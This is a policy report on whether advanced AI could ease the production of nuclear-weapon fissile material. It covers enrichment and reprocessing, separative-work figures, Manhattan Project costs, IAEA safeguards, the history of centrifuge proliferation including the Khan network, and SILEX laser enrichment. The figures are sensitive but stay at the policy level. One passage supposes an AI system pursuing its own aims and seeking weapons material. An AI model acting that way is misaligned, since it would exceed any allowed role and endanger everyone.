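# Could advanced AI make the material for nuclear weapons easier to produce?

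## Why fissile material is the hard part of a nuclear weapon

A nuclear weapon releases energy by fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei in a self-sustaining chain reaction. Very few materials, known as fissile materials, can sustain such a reaction, and weapons programmes have relied on highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Neither occurs naturally in usable form. A government that wants a bomb must make one of them, steal it or get it from someone who has it, and making it requires industrial plants that are expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. This material bottleneck, which is separate from the difficulty of designing the weapon, is a large part of why only nine states have nuclear weapons more than eighty years after the first test.

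How hard it is to produce fissile material depends on the available technology. The gas centrifuge, now the standard enrichment machine, has already made it easier once. Advanced AI might make it easier again, by finding a cheaper production method or by helping people use existing methods. No one has observed AI doing either, and whether it could depends on what exactly makes the material so hard to get.

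### Two routes to the material

When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus splits and releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Uranium-238 cannot sustain this chain reaction by itself, and it makes up 99.3% of natural uranium. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7%, and enrichment is the process of raising that share.

This would be easy if the two differed chemically, but they are isotopes, variants of one element with different numbers of neutrons. The physicist Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, a 2026 explainer, describes their chemical behaviour as essentially identical. Enrichment plants have mostly had to work with the very slight difference in mass. A gas centrifuge spins a uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts outwards, but one machine achieves so little that a plant needs hundreds or thousands of them. (Laser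 isotope separation uses light to tell the isotopes apart; the Australian process SILEX is the best-known current attempt.)

Power reactors mostly run on uranium with up to about 5% uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, classes uranium with 20% or more as highly enriched uranium (HEU). Weapons programmes usually aim for about 90%. The 20% line is partly a convention. The updated version of the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) argues that uranium somewhat below the line is also usable in larger amounts.

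Plutonium comes from reactors, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A chemical plant then separates the plutonium from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls this separation easier than enrichment, since plutonium and uranium are different elements and ordinary chemical techniques can separate them. Holdren calls reprocessing technology more demanding, more dangerous and harder to conceal than enrichment. Both can be right, because the chemistry is well established, but spent fuel is so radioactive that operators must work behind heavy shielding with remote-handling equipment. They also need a reactor to produce the spent fuel.

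### How much work one weapon's worth takes

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, or SWU. The number of SWU a job requires depends on the concentration of uranium-235 in the uranium that goes in, in the product and in the waste. A better machine delivers SWU more cheaply or in a smaller building, but it cannot reduce the number a given job requires.

Estimating how many weapons a plant could supply also requires a standard amount of material. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for HEU.

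A significant quantity is a planning figure that helps determine how often IAEA inspectors must visit. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) says it is a mistake to read it as the minimum for a bomb, as people often do. The figure is set for convenience and partly for political reasons. The US Department of Energy uses a plutonium figure half as large, and Moore notes that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often on an already tight budget.

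By Holdren's figures, making one kilogram of 93% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes 202 separative work units (SWU). A significant quantity at that enrichment is about 27 kg of metal, which takes a little over 5,000 SWU and about six tonnes of natural uranium. It takes that much natural uranium because each tonne contains only 7 kg of uranium-235 and, in Holdren's example, nearly half of that stays in the waste.

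Five thousand SWU is small by the standards of the civil industry. On Holdren's figures, the fuel for one large power reactor takes about 146,000 SWU a year to enrich, and the same capacity could produce about 27 significant quantities a year. Most of the work also comes early in enrichment: uranium at the 5% level of reactor fuel has already had 71% of the separative work that weapons-grade material requires. Whatever its owners intend, a plant that makes only reactor fuel therefore already does much of the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium.

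Energy is not a serious obstacle either. Modern centrifuges use 100 to 150 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so at American industrial prices the electricity for one significant quantity would cost well under $100,000. A newcomer lacks the plant and the people who can make it run.

### What the first programme spent its money on

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort that produced the first bombs, is the best-known example of how much of a nuclear weapons program's spending goes to fissile material. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which takes its breakdown from the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, puts total spending through the end of 1945 at about $1.89 billion in the dollars of the time, or $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars.

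| Site or purpose | Millions of dollars, to end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium enrichment) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos (weapon design) | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together took about 84% of the Manhattan Project's money. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, took 4%. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that about 73% of the total went on plant (most plausibly construction and other one-off costs) and the rest on operations. It concludes that the bomb was arguably more an industrial project than a scientific one, and quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, telling Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists,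 there also would be no atomic bomb".

Wellerstein uses Germany as a comparison. Its physicists had several things wrong but were not hopelessly behind, yet the country never came close to turning laboratory knowledge into industrial production. He also says the popular story focuses so heavily on physics because the physics was the easiest part to declassify. Official accounts left out the chemistry, the metallurgy and the engineering know-how of the big plants.

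The 84% is only a rough guide to difficulty. The United States paid for three enrichment methods and the plutonium route at once during the war, which a later programme that knew what worked would not need to do. Money is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since employing a few hundred brilliant people costs less than building a factory. But specialists who study later programmes rank the steps in much the same way. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls fissile material production "the most difficult step" in building a weapon, and the Union of Concerned Scientists calls the lack of such material the main constraint.

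### Why monitoring follows the material

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, and making that material requires specialized facilities, so the facilities and the material are the natural things to monitor. Inspectors can weigh, sample and count the uranium that passes through an enrichment hall, but they have much less to find when the work is calculations on a computer.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. Under this system, known as safeguards, the IAEA checks each state's accounts against its own measurements, installs seals and surveillance equipment, and takes environmental samples. It looks for material missing from declared stocks, undeclared production at declared sites, and nuclear activity that the state has not declared at all. The agency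 began paying much more attention to the last of these in the 1990s, when it strengthened its system after undeclared activities were discovered in some states. States then agreed on a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it.

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, but the terms vary. The five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voluntarily offer selected facilities for safeguards, while agreements with India, Israel and Pakistan cover only specified items.

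Inspectors cannot physically stop a state from making a weapon. Wood and colleagues say that inspections rely on deterrence through timely detection, which means detecting a violation early enough for other governments to act. The IAEA assumes that a state would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium or HEU metal into finished weapon components, one to three weeks if it started with compounds such as oxides, and three to twelve months if it started with natural or low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that every necessary plant already exists and that the rest of the weapon is ready. Even so, once a state has the separated material, little time remains for diplomacy.

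Export controls apply earlier, to the equipment used to make the material. The treaty bars its members from supplying specialised production equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless the resulting material comes under safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, has stricter guidelines, reproduced by the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012). Under these, suppliers should not authorise transfers of enrichment or reprocessing technology to a country outside the treaty or in breach of its safeguards agreement. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires all states to maintain export controls and to make proliferation by private actors a crime. Wood and colleagues thought the resolution important but imperfect, and hard for poor countries to carry out.

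The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* defines breakout time as the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, and points out that every country has a breakout time. For uranium, it depends on the country's enrichment capacity and on the size and enrichment level of the uranium stockpile the country starts with (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

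Iran shows how much breakout time can change. An earlier Congressional Research Service report put Iran's at two to three months in 2013, and at one year under the 2015 agreement that limited its nuclear programme. The Californian television station KEYT reported that, after the United States left the agreement, the Pentagon official Colin Kahl told a congressional hearing that the time had fallen from about 12 months in 2018 to about 12 days. Holdren writes that outsiders cannot say how long breakout would take since the American strikes on Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, because nobody has said publicly how much of the uranium and how many of the centrifuges remain usable.

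These numbers measure material only. In 2013, when Iran's breakout time was two to three months, a senior American diplomat estimated that Iran could need as much as a year to produce a finished weapon. So for a state that already has a working enrichment industry, material may no longer be the slowest step. The bottleneck is acquiring that industry, and breakout estimates don't include the time that takes. They also tend to assume that the state would use its declared plants, so they don't account for secret ones.

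### What AI would have to change

The question is whether AI could reduce the plant, money and time needed to make a first significant quantity so much that a new producer could make it before others noticed and responded. Lead time and signatures matter throughout this report. Lead time is the time from the decision to develop a production method to the first useful output. A signature is any observable sign of the work, such as a building, a heat source, an emission or a purchase.

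AI could make a difference just by supplying knowledge that already exists. The useful measure is uplift, which is how much better a person performs with an AI system than with the tools available without it. Wellerstein's history suggests that textbook physics would add little, since physicists in many countries had the basic ideas before 1945. Help with the engineering might add more, although some of that is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that documents do not fully convey. Good advice might save a programme years of mistakes, but it would still have to build an ordinary plant, with much the same construction, purchases and power supply.

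A newly invented production method would still have to supply the 5,000 SWU, but it might do so in a smaller building, with less power, or with parts that aren't on any export control list. It could also be cheaper and harder to detect. However, turning the idea into a working plant would take time.

AI could also speed up construction through faster design, automated manufacturing or eventually robots. Nearly three-quarters of the wartime spending went on building plants, so there is a lot of construction to speed up. A conventional plant built quickly would be just as visible as one built slowly, but a system that relies on timely detection would have less time to detect it before it started producing.

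The answer also depends on who is seeking AI's help. A small group has no territory, uranium mines or industry. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports the general view that access to nuclear material is the main bottleneck for such a group, and treats the security of existing stocks as the urgent concern. The experts consulted for the paper expected AI to help mainly by gathering and processing information quickly, and some doubted how much of that was new. They were considering theft and sabotage, not production. For a small group to make its own material, production would have to become vastly cheaper, close to the "easy nukes" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined in a thought experiment.

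States without nuclear weapons vary widely in their access to fissile material. Friess, Kütt and colleagues report in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* that every state that operates a reactor or an enrichment plant has some capability to produce weapon-usable material. Japan owns 44.5 tonnes of separated plutonium, and the 8.7 tonnes it keeps at home amount to more than a thousand significant quantities, all under safeguards. A lack of material is therefore not what keeps Japan from building a bomb. A cheaper way to produce material would matter far more to a government that wants a weapon and has no nuclear industry, or has one under close inspection.

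Another possible actor is one with a technological lead, which could be a state or, in some arguments, an AI system pursuing its own aims. Friess and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 361 tonnes of HEU in weapons or available for them. It stopped producing HEU in 1992, and cheaper enrichment would benefit it very little. China has an estimated 14 tonnes, so a new method could make more of a difference there. An AI system would start with no stockpile, and it would need buildings, uranium and a means of doing physical work, or people willing to provide them.

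## What the record of earlier enrichment methods shows

During the Second World War, enriching uranium for a bomb required a plant that only a great power could afford. By the 1960s, engineers had centrifuges that could do it in a small building. The record since then suggests that easier enrichment did not quickly lead to many more nuclear-armed states. Of the nine states that have nuclear weapons today, only Pakistan made its first bomb with uranium from centrifuges. Specialists disagree about why centrifuges spread much further than the weapons did, and the reason affects what another improvement in enrichment would do.

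### From gaseous diffusion to the centrifuge

The largest enrichment plant of the war, K-25 at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, used a method called gaseous diffusion. Compressors force a uranium gas through a porous barrier, and the molecules that contain the lighter isotope get through very slightly more often. Each pass enriches the gas only slightly, so it has to go through many barriers, and the compressors use electricity at every one. The K-25 History Center's *THE WAR EFFORT IN EAST TENNESSEE* describes the plant as a four-storey, U-shaped building nearly a mile from end to end, with thousands of compressors and diffusion vessels on a single floor.

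The best-known comparison of K-25 with a centrifuge plant comes from Kemp (2014), *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and former adviser to the US State Department, also co-wrote the 2008 article with Wood and Glaser. In a passage that Milan (2025) reproduces in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, he writes that K-25 employed some 12,000 people during the war, covered 44 acres under one roof, and in 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. He writes that a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

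Other sources give larger figures for K-25. The K-25 History Center says employment peaked at just over 25,000 in May 1945, possibly because it counts construction workers, and a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific and technical information, puts the area at about 60 acres. These differences barely affect the comparison with a cafeteria.

A rough calculation suggests that a cafeteria-sized plant is plausible. Based on Holdren's figures for separative work and electricity, enriching one significant quantity a year would take an average of roughly 60 to 90 kilowatts, which one diesel generator can supply. Wood and colleagues say that a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, so a plant drawing that much power would cover roughly 360 to 540 square metres, about the size of a basketball court.

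Kemp's comparison exaggerates the gain in one respect. The United States built K-25 to supply an arsenal, while his centrifuge plant supplies one bomb a year, so part of the difference in size comes from the difference in output. Power per square metre is a fairer measure of how conspicuous a building is. Wood and colleagues put it at 10,000 watts for diffusion, about sixty times the figure for centrifuges.

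A would-be nuclear state needs only the smallest plant that works at first, but small diffusion plants were very uneconomical. *Market Power in Uranium Enrichment* describes economies of scale so strong that they kept states without nuclear weapons from considering enrichment at all. Centrifuges let newcomers build commercially competitive plants that were much smaller and had a fraction of the electricity costs.

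The saving in money is harder to estimate. The wartime spending at Oak Ridge covered three enrichment methods, not just diffusion, while Kemp's $20 million estimate covers only the centrifuge plant. A programme would also have to pay for uranium, the chemical plants that turn it into gas and back into metal, and the weapon. Even with generous allowances for these costs, enrichment went from straining the American wartime economy to being something a small government could fit into its budget.

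Inventing a practical centrifuge took much longer than any later country took to copy it. According to Wood and colleagues, two British scientists suggested separating isotopes by centrifuge in 1919, and researchers in several countries then tried and failed for more than a decade. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia succeeded with chlorine in 1934. The Manhattan Project tried the centrifuge for uranium but failed because the machines were mechanically unreliable. The practical version came from the Soviet Union after the war, where Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, worked on it. American intelligence agents intercepted Zippe on his release in 1956, and he went to Virginia to repeat his work. Nearly forty years passed between the idea and a machine that others could copy, although the physics was understood for most of that time.

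### Kemp's survey of centrifuge programmes

Kemp argues more broadly that most states can now build a basic centrifuge by themselves. He examined the history of 21 programmes in about twenty countries and, as he explains in MIT News' *3 Questions*, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He also studied what building a centrifuge requires of its makers. He concluded that technology was once a real barrier but slowly stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s.

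Kemp's explanation is that ordinary industry has improved everywhere, while the basic centrifuge, which dates from the 1960s, has not become any harder to make. Tools that were state of the art when the United States designed its nonproliferation policy in the 1950s are now common. He therefore concludes that nearly all states could make the basic machine without foreign help or materials that exporters could control.

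Reports of Kemp's study give slightly different counts. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) says that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", a level that Kemp thinks many or most developing countries could now reach. Peter Jenkins, Britain's ambassador to the IAEA from 2001 to 2006, says in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. The two numbers may measure different things, since a country can use very few people and still get help from abroad. Both are about two-thirds of the countries in the study.

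Kemp also cites once-secret American and British government studies that came to similar conclusions. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, describes one by Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission. The company found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could covertly develop a centrifuge plant for a weapons programme, though it would need help from more experienced countries to do so quickly. The study is useful evidence because it predates the covert centrifuge programmes of Pakistan and Iran, so its conclusion could not have been fitted to their cases.

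Kemp concludes that governments rely too much on controlling technology and should pay more attention to why states want weapons. He does not want to abolish the controls. Jenkins reports his view that they force a state to develop the machine itself and spend time solving the problems that come up. According to Nextgov, Kemp also thinks they are useful against high-performance centrifuges and against ways of making fissile material that don't use centrifuges. That last exception limits how far his findings apply to a new method, because he studied an old machine with decades of published work behind it, which a new process would lack.

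Another important exception is that a state still has to know how to run a research and development programme, which Kemp calls the part that remains hard. He thinks political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions held the work back in Libya and possibly in Iraq, and he expects the same of "a small subset of future proliferators".

### How long national programmes took

Kemp's development times show how quickly a capable team can design a centrifuge. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, cites him for the figure that home-grown programmes that chose a simple design took an average of two years to complete it, compared with six years for the centrifuge that Pakistan eventually used. The full lead time is longer, because a state would then have to manufacture the machines in large numbers, install them and run them until they had produced a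 significant quantity of enriched uranium.

It is difficult to say how much longer, because the published histories of the better-known programmes use different start and end points. The dates for Iraq and Iran below come from Wood and colleagues.

| Programme | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-grown, simple design (average) | Start of development | Completed design | 2 years |
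| Pakistan | Start of development | Completed design | 6 years |
| Iraq | Programme begins, summer 1987 | Test of a centrifuge, January 1991 | About 3.5 years |
| Iran | First blueprints and parts arrive, 1987 | Connected group of centrifuges produces a little low-enriched uranium, April 2006 | About 19 years |

Iraq's programme floundered until several disaffected German engineers helped it build a modified version of an old European design. Iran's nineteen years include a diplomatic suspension of enrichment from late 2003 to January 2006, so engineering trouble does not account for all of the delay. Iran moved much faster once its machines worked. According to Jenkins, it had 19,000 centrifuges by 2014, eight years after that first small output.

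The two-year average probably makes the job look easier than it is. It excludes programmes that never produced a working design, and governments that expected to fail may never have started. Completion times are also a poor measure of difficulty because governments differed in how badly they wanted the result. A few researchers working without urgency in a rich country might take the same three years as a national emergency effort in a poor one.

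The average shows that a small, competent team can get a basic centrifuge working in a couple of years once it knows that it can be done.

### The Khan network

The main case against Kemp's optimism about what states can do starts with Pakistan's six years. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan copied centrifuge blueprints at Urenco, the European enrichment consortium that employed him in the Netherlands. He took them home and used his European contacts to build the plant that made the material for Pakistan's first bomb. He later sold parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya, and North Korea also obtained centrifuge technology from him. Iraq turned him down because it suspected a sting.

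Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, argues that Khan's help slowed his buyers down. He treats this network as the case where the spread of technology should have sped up proliferation the most, since buyers could get designs, components and advice from a man who had already enriched uranium.

Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan stole it, and his copies were incomplete and inaccurate. They also lacked tacit knowledge, such as why the designers had preferred one material to another or how they had settled on particular dimensions. Without those reasons, a team cannot easily tell which details are essential or what to change when a machine fails. Pakistan dropped a simpler centrifuge of its own in favour of Khan's more complicated one, and then had to redo its other enrichment plans to match.

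Pakistani industry could not make everything the new design called for, so Khan had to buy abroad. According to Montgomery, the uranium programme also suffered from damaging competition with the plutonium programme and from little or no oversight of Khan. His customers received a difficult machine and were less able to make it work. Khan said of the Iranians and Libyans that they "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". Iran recognised that it had bought a poor design, but could not test its first centrifuge based on a new one until 2009.

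Buying from one supplier also made the customers easier to catch, since their centrifuges used the same parts. Anyone who learned what Pakistan was ordering knew what to look for elsewhere. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya, and in 2003 they intercepted the ship *BBC China* after following its cargo from the factory. Discovering the network exposed parts of both Pakistan's programme and its customers'. According to Montgomery, what outsiders learned about the machines also helped them sabotage Iran's enrichment, including with the Stuxnet computer virus. Governments tightened their export controls after the network's discovery, and *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*, a Congressional Research Service report, cites Pakistani and American officials who argued that Pakistan had tightened its controls too.

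Montgomery describes convincing mechanisms, but his conclusion that the net effect was a success for nonproliferation is hard to accept. Pakistan got the bomb, and Iran eventually came within days of having enough material for one. North Korea chose the better of Khan's two designs, was probably making the parts itself by 2009, and now has a larger stockpile as a result, although its first test, in 2006, used plutonium. Nobody knows how these countries would have done without Khan, so we can't show that he slowed them down.

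The comparison between six years and two cannot settle whether foreign help slows a programme. As Montgomery points out, countries that look for foreign help tend to be the ones that doubt their own engineers, so Pakistan might have taken longer than average with any design. Union Carbide had expected outside help to make a weak country's programme faster, and the National Security Archive treats Pakistan and Iran as examples of this. Montgomery may still be right about Pakistan, which gave up a simpler option. It is doubtful that Libya had a faster domestic programme to disrupt.

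### Political restraint or lack of skill

Montgomery takes up a question from the political scientist Jacques Hymans, who asked why so few states have nuclear weapons when more and more are able to build them. Kemp answers that most of the others don't want them enough. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges independently and never built a weapon, and he told MIT News that most countries with the capability haven't built one either. They have economic and security ties that a bomb would put at risk, and they seem content knowing they could build one later.

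Jenkins gives much of the credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By 2014 nearly every state had joined, and he counts only nine that outsiders knew or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining. All but Iraq and Syria, he says, stopped well short of a weapon, by choice or persuasion. North Korea, which joined, left and then tested a bomb, is hard to reconcile with this account. He thinks members value the security the treaty gives them against their neighbours, and that some also fear what might happen to them while trying to build a bomb.

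The competing answer is that building a bomb is still too hard for many of the governments that want one. Montgomery draws on work by several scholars, including Hymans's book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). Regimes built around one ruler and his personal favours seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than others but succeed less often, because they govern their programmes badly. On this account, programmes are slow for reasons that have little to do with the difficulty of enrichment itself, and a ruler who cannot manage a large technical organisation will get poor results even with good designs.

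*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on illicit procurement, goes further, saying that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own. If that is right, Kemp's "nearly all states" is too broad. But buying parts abroad doesn't prove that they lacked the ability, because a government in a hurry might buy parts it could have learned to make. Montgomery thinks buying abroad appealed partly as a short cut and partly because of a lack of confidence in domestic industry.

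Both explanations have good evidence, largely because each side is looking at different countries. Many of the states that built centrifuges without help were stable and well-organised, and had no pressing wish for a bomb. The states that seemed to want one badly were mostly less well-run, and they got help. A group of poor, determined states that tried to build a simple centrifuge entirely by themselves would settle the question, but the historical record contains few if any clear examples. Kemp is therefore extrapolating from more stable, better-organised states when he says that such a state could do it, and anyone who says it couldn't is relying on states that got help.

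The governments that did try, or seemed to, had mixed results. Pakistan and North Korea got weapons. Iran built a large enrichment industry after a very slow start. War cut Iraq's programme short when it had only just tested a machine, and Libya gave up under American and British pressure with little to show for its money. Five cases are too few for a success rate, but they don't suggest that bad management makes the task impossible, since North Korea got weapons even though its scientific administration is far from open. Poor organisation seems to delay a determined government by years, during which other governments may find out and act.

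Timing makes the record even harder to interpret. By Kemp's dating, the technical barrier fell in the 1970s and 1980s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and safeguards and export controls grew stronger over the same decades, often in response to newly discovered programmes. No one can compare this history with one in which centrifuges became easier to build and the treaty didn't exist, so the small number of nuclear-armed states doesn't prove that easier enrichment is harmless. Easier enrichment may have been harmful but met with a strong enough response.

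Secrecy also makes the record incomplete, because historians can study only the programmes that governments admitted to or outsiders exposed. Surveys may miss small projects that failed in secret, which would make centrifuge enrichment look easier than it is, or hidden plants that worked, which would make it look harder.

Restraint probably explains most of the gap between the number of states that could build a bomb and the number that have. Montgomery partly accepts this, attributing the limited efforts of Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany to a lack of clear motive. Skill and organisation do more to explain why the governments that pursued a bomb took so long.

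### What a further improvement would change

If most capable states hold back by choice, cheaper enrichment would not by itself change their minds, because they can already get a plant for tens of millions of dollars. Even if the true cost is ten times Kemp's estimate, $200 million is within many defence budgets. The move from diffusion to centrifuges brought enrichment within reach of many states, so the next improvement could add far fewer.

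That holds for cost, but restraint also depends on other things. Jenkins attributes part of it to a latecomer's fear of what could happen before it has a bomb. A method that was quicker or harder to notice would reduce that risk. Centrifuges have already done this. According to Wood and colleagues, the owners of a plant making reactor fuel could begin producing weapons-grade uranium within days, and small secret plants are far harder to find than diffusion plants were. A further reduction in time or visibility could matter to a government that had decided pursuing a bomb was too dangerous, even if it had never worried about the price.

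A new method might not help a government that struggles with organisation and skill. Pakistan set aside a simple machine for a more advanced one and, if Montgomery is right, lost years as a result. A newly invented process, whether devised by people or by a computer, would have no experienced operators anywhere, so the government could not hire anyone to fix it when it went wrong. Such a government would gain more from help with existing methods. The stolen blueprints did not explain the reasons behind the design, and a competent adviser might have supplied some of them. An AI system could perhaps do the same, though Montgomery expects emerging technologies, including AI, to run into the same obstacles as earlier ones. Advice would not give Libya a machine-tool industry or experienced technicians.

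AI might have a larger effect on invention. The centrifuge took nearly forty years to become practical, and then other countries developed their own versions in about two years. If AI shortened the first stage for some new process, the record suggests that capable states could copy it quickly, provided ordinary workshops could make the equipment. The centrifuge met that condition after a couple of decades of general industrial progress. A process that needed rare equipment would not meet it, and the controls that Kemp still values would have more to restrict.

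Governments would also struggle to keep a cheaper method to themselves if it was commercially viable. Wood and colleagues call the centrifuge essentially impossible to abandon, because it is also the most economical way to make reactor fuel. Countries that have or plan reactors have a legitimate reason to want their own enrichment plant. They can afford an uncompetitive one, because nuclear electricity would cost less than 10% more even if domestic enrichment cost three times the market price. With a cheaper method, they would have the same reason to want a plant and would pay less for it.

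Montgomery's expectation that governments will adapt is reasonable for technology that spreads by sale. Khan's customers were discovered partly because they were buying the same parts from the same people. If a state developed a new process on its own, using goods available in any industrial economy, investigators would have no earlier customer to learn from or supplier to trace.

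## How long SILEX laser enrichment has taken to develop

Engineers have been working on laser enrichment for about fifty years, longer than the nearly forty it took to develop a centrifuge that others could copy, and nobody has yet built a commercial plant. Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), an American company, is the closest to doing so and plans to start production at Paducah, Kentucky, by the end of 2030. It will use SILEX, an Australian process that already had American funding in 1996. Much of the time since then has been spent on problems that have little to do with lasers.

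### The principle

Isotopes absorb slightly different colours of light, so a precisely tuned laser can act on one more than another. SILEX applies this to uranium hexafluoride, the same gas that centrifuges use. *SILEX*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, outlines the process. The light interacts slightly more with molecules that contain uranium-235 and changes how they behave in the gas flow, which lets other equipment draw off gas that is a little richer in that isotope. Each pass enriches the gas only modestly, so it has to go through repeatedly. The engineering details are secret.

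Each pass through the SILEX process may enrich uranium more than a pass through a typical centrifuge, so a plant might need fewer stages and less space. Patrick White of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that favours advanced nuclear energy, told Louisville Public Media that he expected a plant to be much smaller and use much less energy, "if you're ever able to actually make it work" (*Land deal struck in Paducah for potential first-of-its-kind laser uranium enrichment facility*). GLE also says that its process uses less energy, but CSIS warns that independent verification is limited.

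### American programmes before SILEX

The Los Alamos laboratory explored using lasers on uranium hexafluoride in the 1970s. According to Laser Focus World's *Laser Isotope Separation* (2007), the US Department of Energy later dropped that approach in favour of using lasers on a vapour of uranium atoms. That method didn't lead to a commercial plant either. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026) describes the Paducah plant as the world's first commercial laser enrichment facility.

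The cost of these efforts is hard to determine. In *NRC Licenses Laser Enrichment Facility* (2012), Michael Goldsworthy, then chief executive of the Australian company Silex Systems, spoke of more than 40 years of research and "billions of dollars". His figure covers governments and companies around the world, so it doesn't give the American share. He also had an interest in making the race sound long and expensive.

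The American programmes had government money and the support of a national laboratory, so a shortage of private investors can't explain why they didn't lead to a plant. The engineering was probably harder than supporters had hoped. The United States also had less reason to hurry than a newcomer would, because it already had working diffusion plants, including one at Paducah that ran until 2013.

### From Australia to the 2012 licence

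Goldsworthy and Horst Struve developed SILEX in Australia, and the United States Enrichment Corporation supported their work from 1996 to 2002. General Electric took a licence to the process in 2006.

John Lyman of Los Alamos, an outside expert, visited Silex Systems with three IAEA representatives in February 2005, when the process was between those two backers. He concluded that SILEX could not at that time produce significant amounts of HEU, and Laser Focus World reports that he pointed to several important limits on how much material it could process. His findings are evidence that the process was still immature nine years after American funding began.

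General Electric developed SILEX through GLE, which it owned with the Japanese company Hitachi and the Canadian uranium producer Cameco. According to the NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment Facility Licensing*, the regulator approved laser research at a General Electric site in Wilmington, North Carolina, in May 2008, GLE built a pilot facility there called the Test Loop, and in June 2009 GLE applied to build a full commercial plant on the same site.

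The NRC granted that licence on 25 September 2012, 39 months after the application. It allowed GLE to enrich uranium to 8% uranium-235, enough for reactor fuel, but GLE never built the plant.

### The stall and the change of owners

The NRC attributes the halt partly to forecasts of downward pressure on uranium prices and partly to GLE's main owners leaving. General Electric and Hitachi announced in April 2016 that they wanted to leave, citing changed business priorities and difficult market conditions. CSIS also blames low uranium prices. When uranium is cheap, buyers have less reason to pay for a new way to extract more uranium-235 from each tonne.

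GLE had meanwhile found another use for the process. The old diffusion plant at Paducah had left a huge stock of depleted uranium, known as tails, which still contains some uranium-235. In November 2016 the Department of Energy agreed to sell GLE about 300,000 tonnes of it over 40 years, according to the NRC (200,000 tonnes according to local reports). GLE would raise the uranium-235 concentration of the tails to that of natural uranium and sell the result. According to CSIS, centrifuges can't do this economically.

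The plan still needed an owner willing to pay for it. Silex Systems at one point announced that it was abandoning its attempt to buy a majority stake. According to the NRC's account, last updated in December 2020, GLE was shutting down its operations and preparing its materials for storage or disposal. The work may not have stopped completely, since company sources told Louisville Public Media that research and testing had continued after the 2016 deal.

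The NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)* records that GLE gave up its unused licence on 5 January 2021 as part of the sale, which the parties completed the following month. Silex Systems now owns 51% of GLE and Cameco 49%.

### The 2025 demonstration

The Test Loop has since moved from bench-scale equipment to an industrial-sized separator. In September 2025 GLE announced that it had completed a large-scale demonstration, which put the process at Technology Readiness Level 6 on a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a system proven in normal use). GLE was claiming that a large prototype had worked, but it still had to show that a plant could run reliably for years.

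The demonstration came thirteen years after the first licence, which was granted in 2012. A nuclear licence means that the regulator is satisfied about matters such as safety, security and the environment. It doesn't mean that the process is ready for commercial use or profitable.

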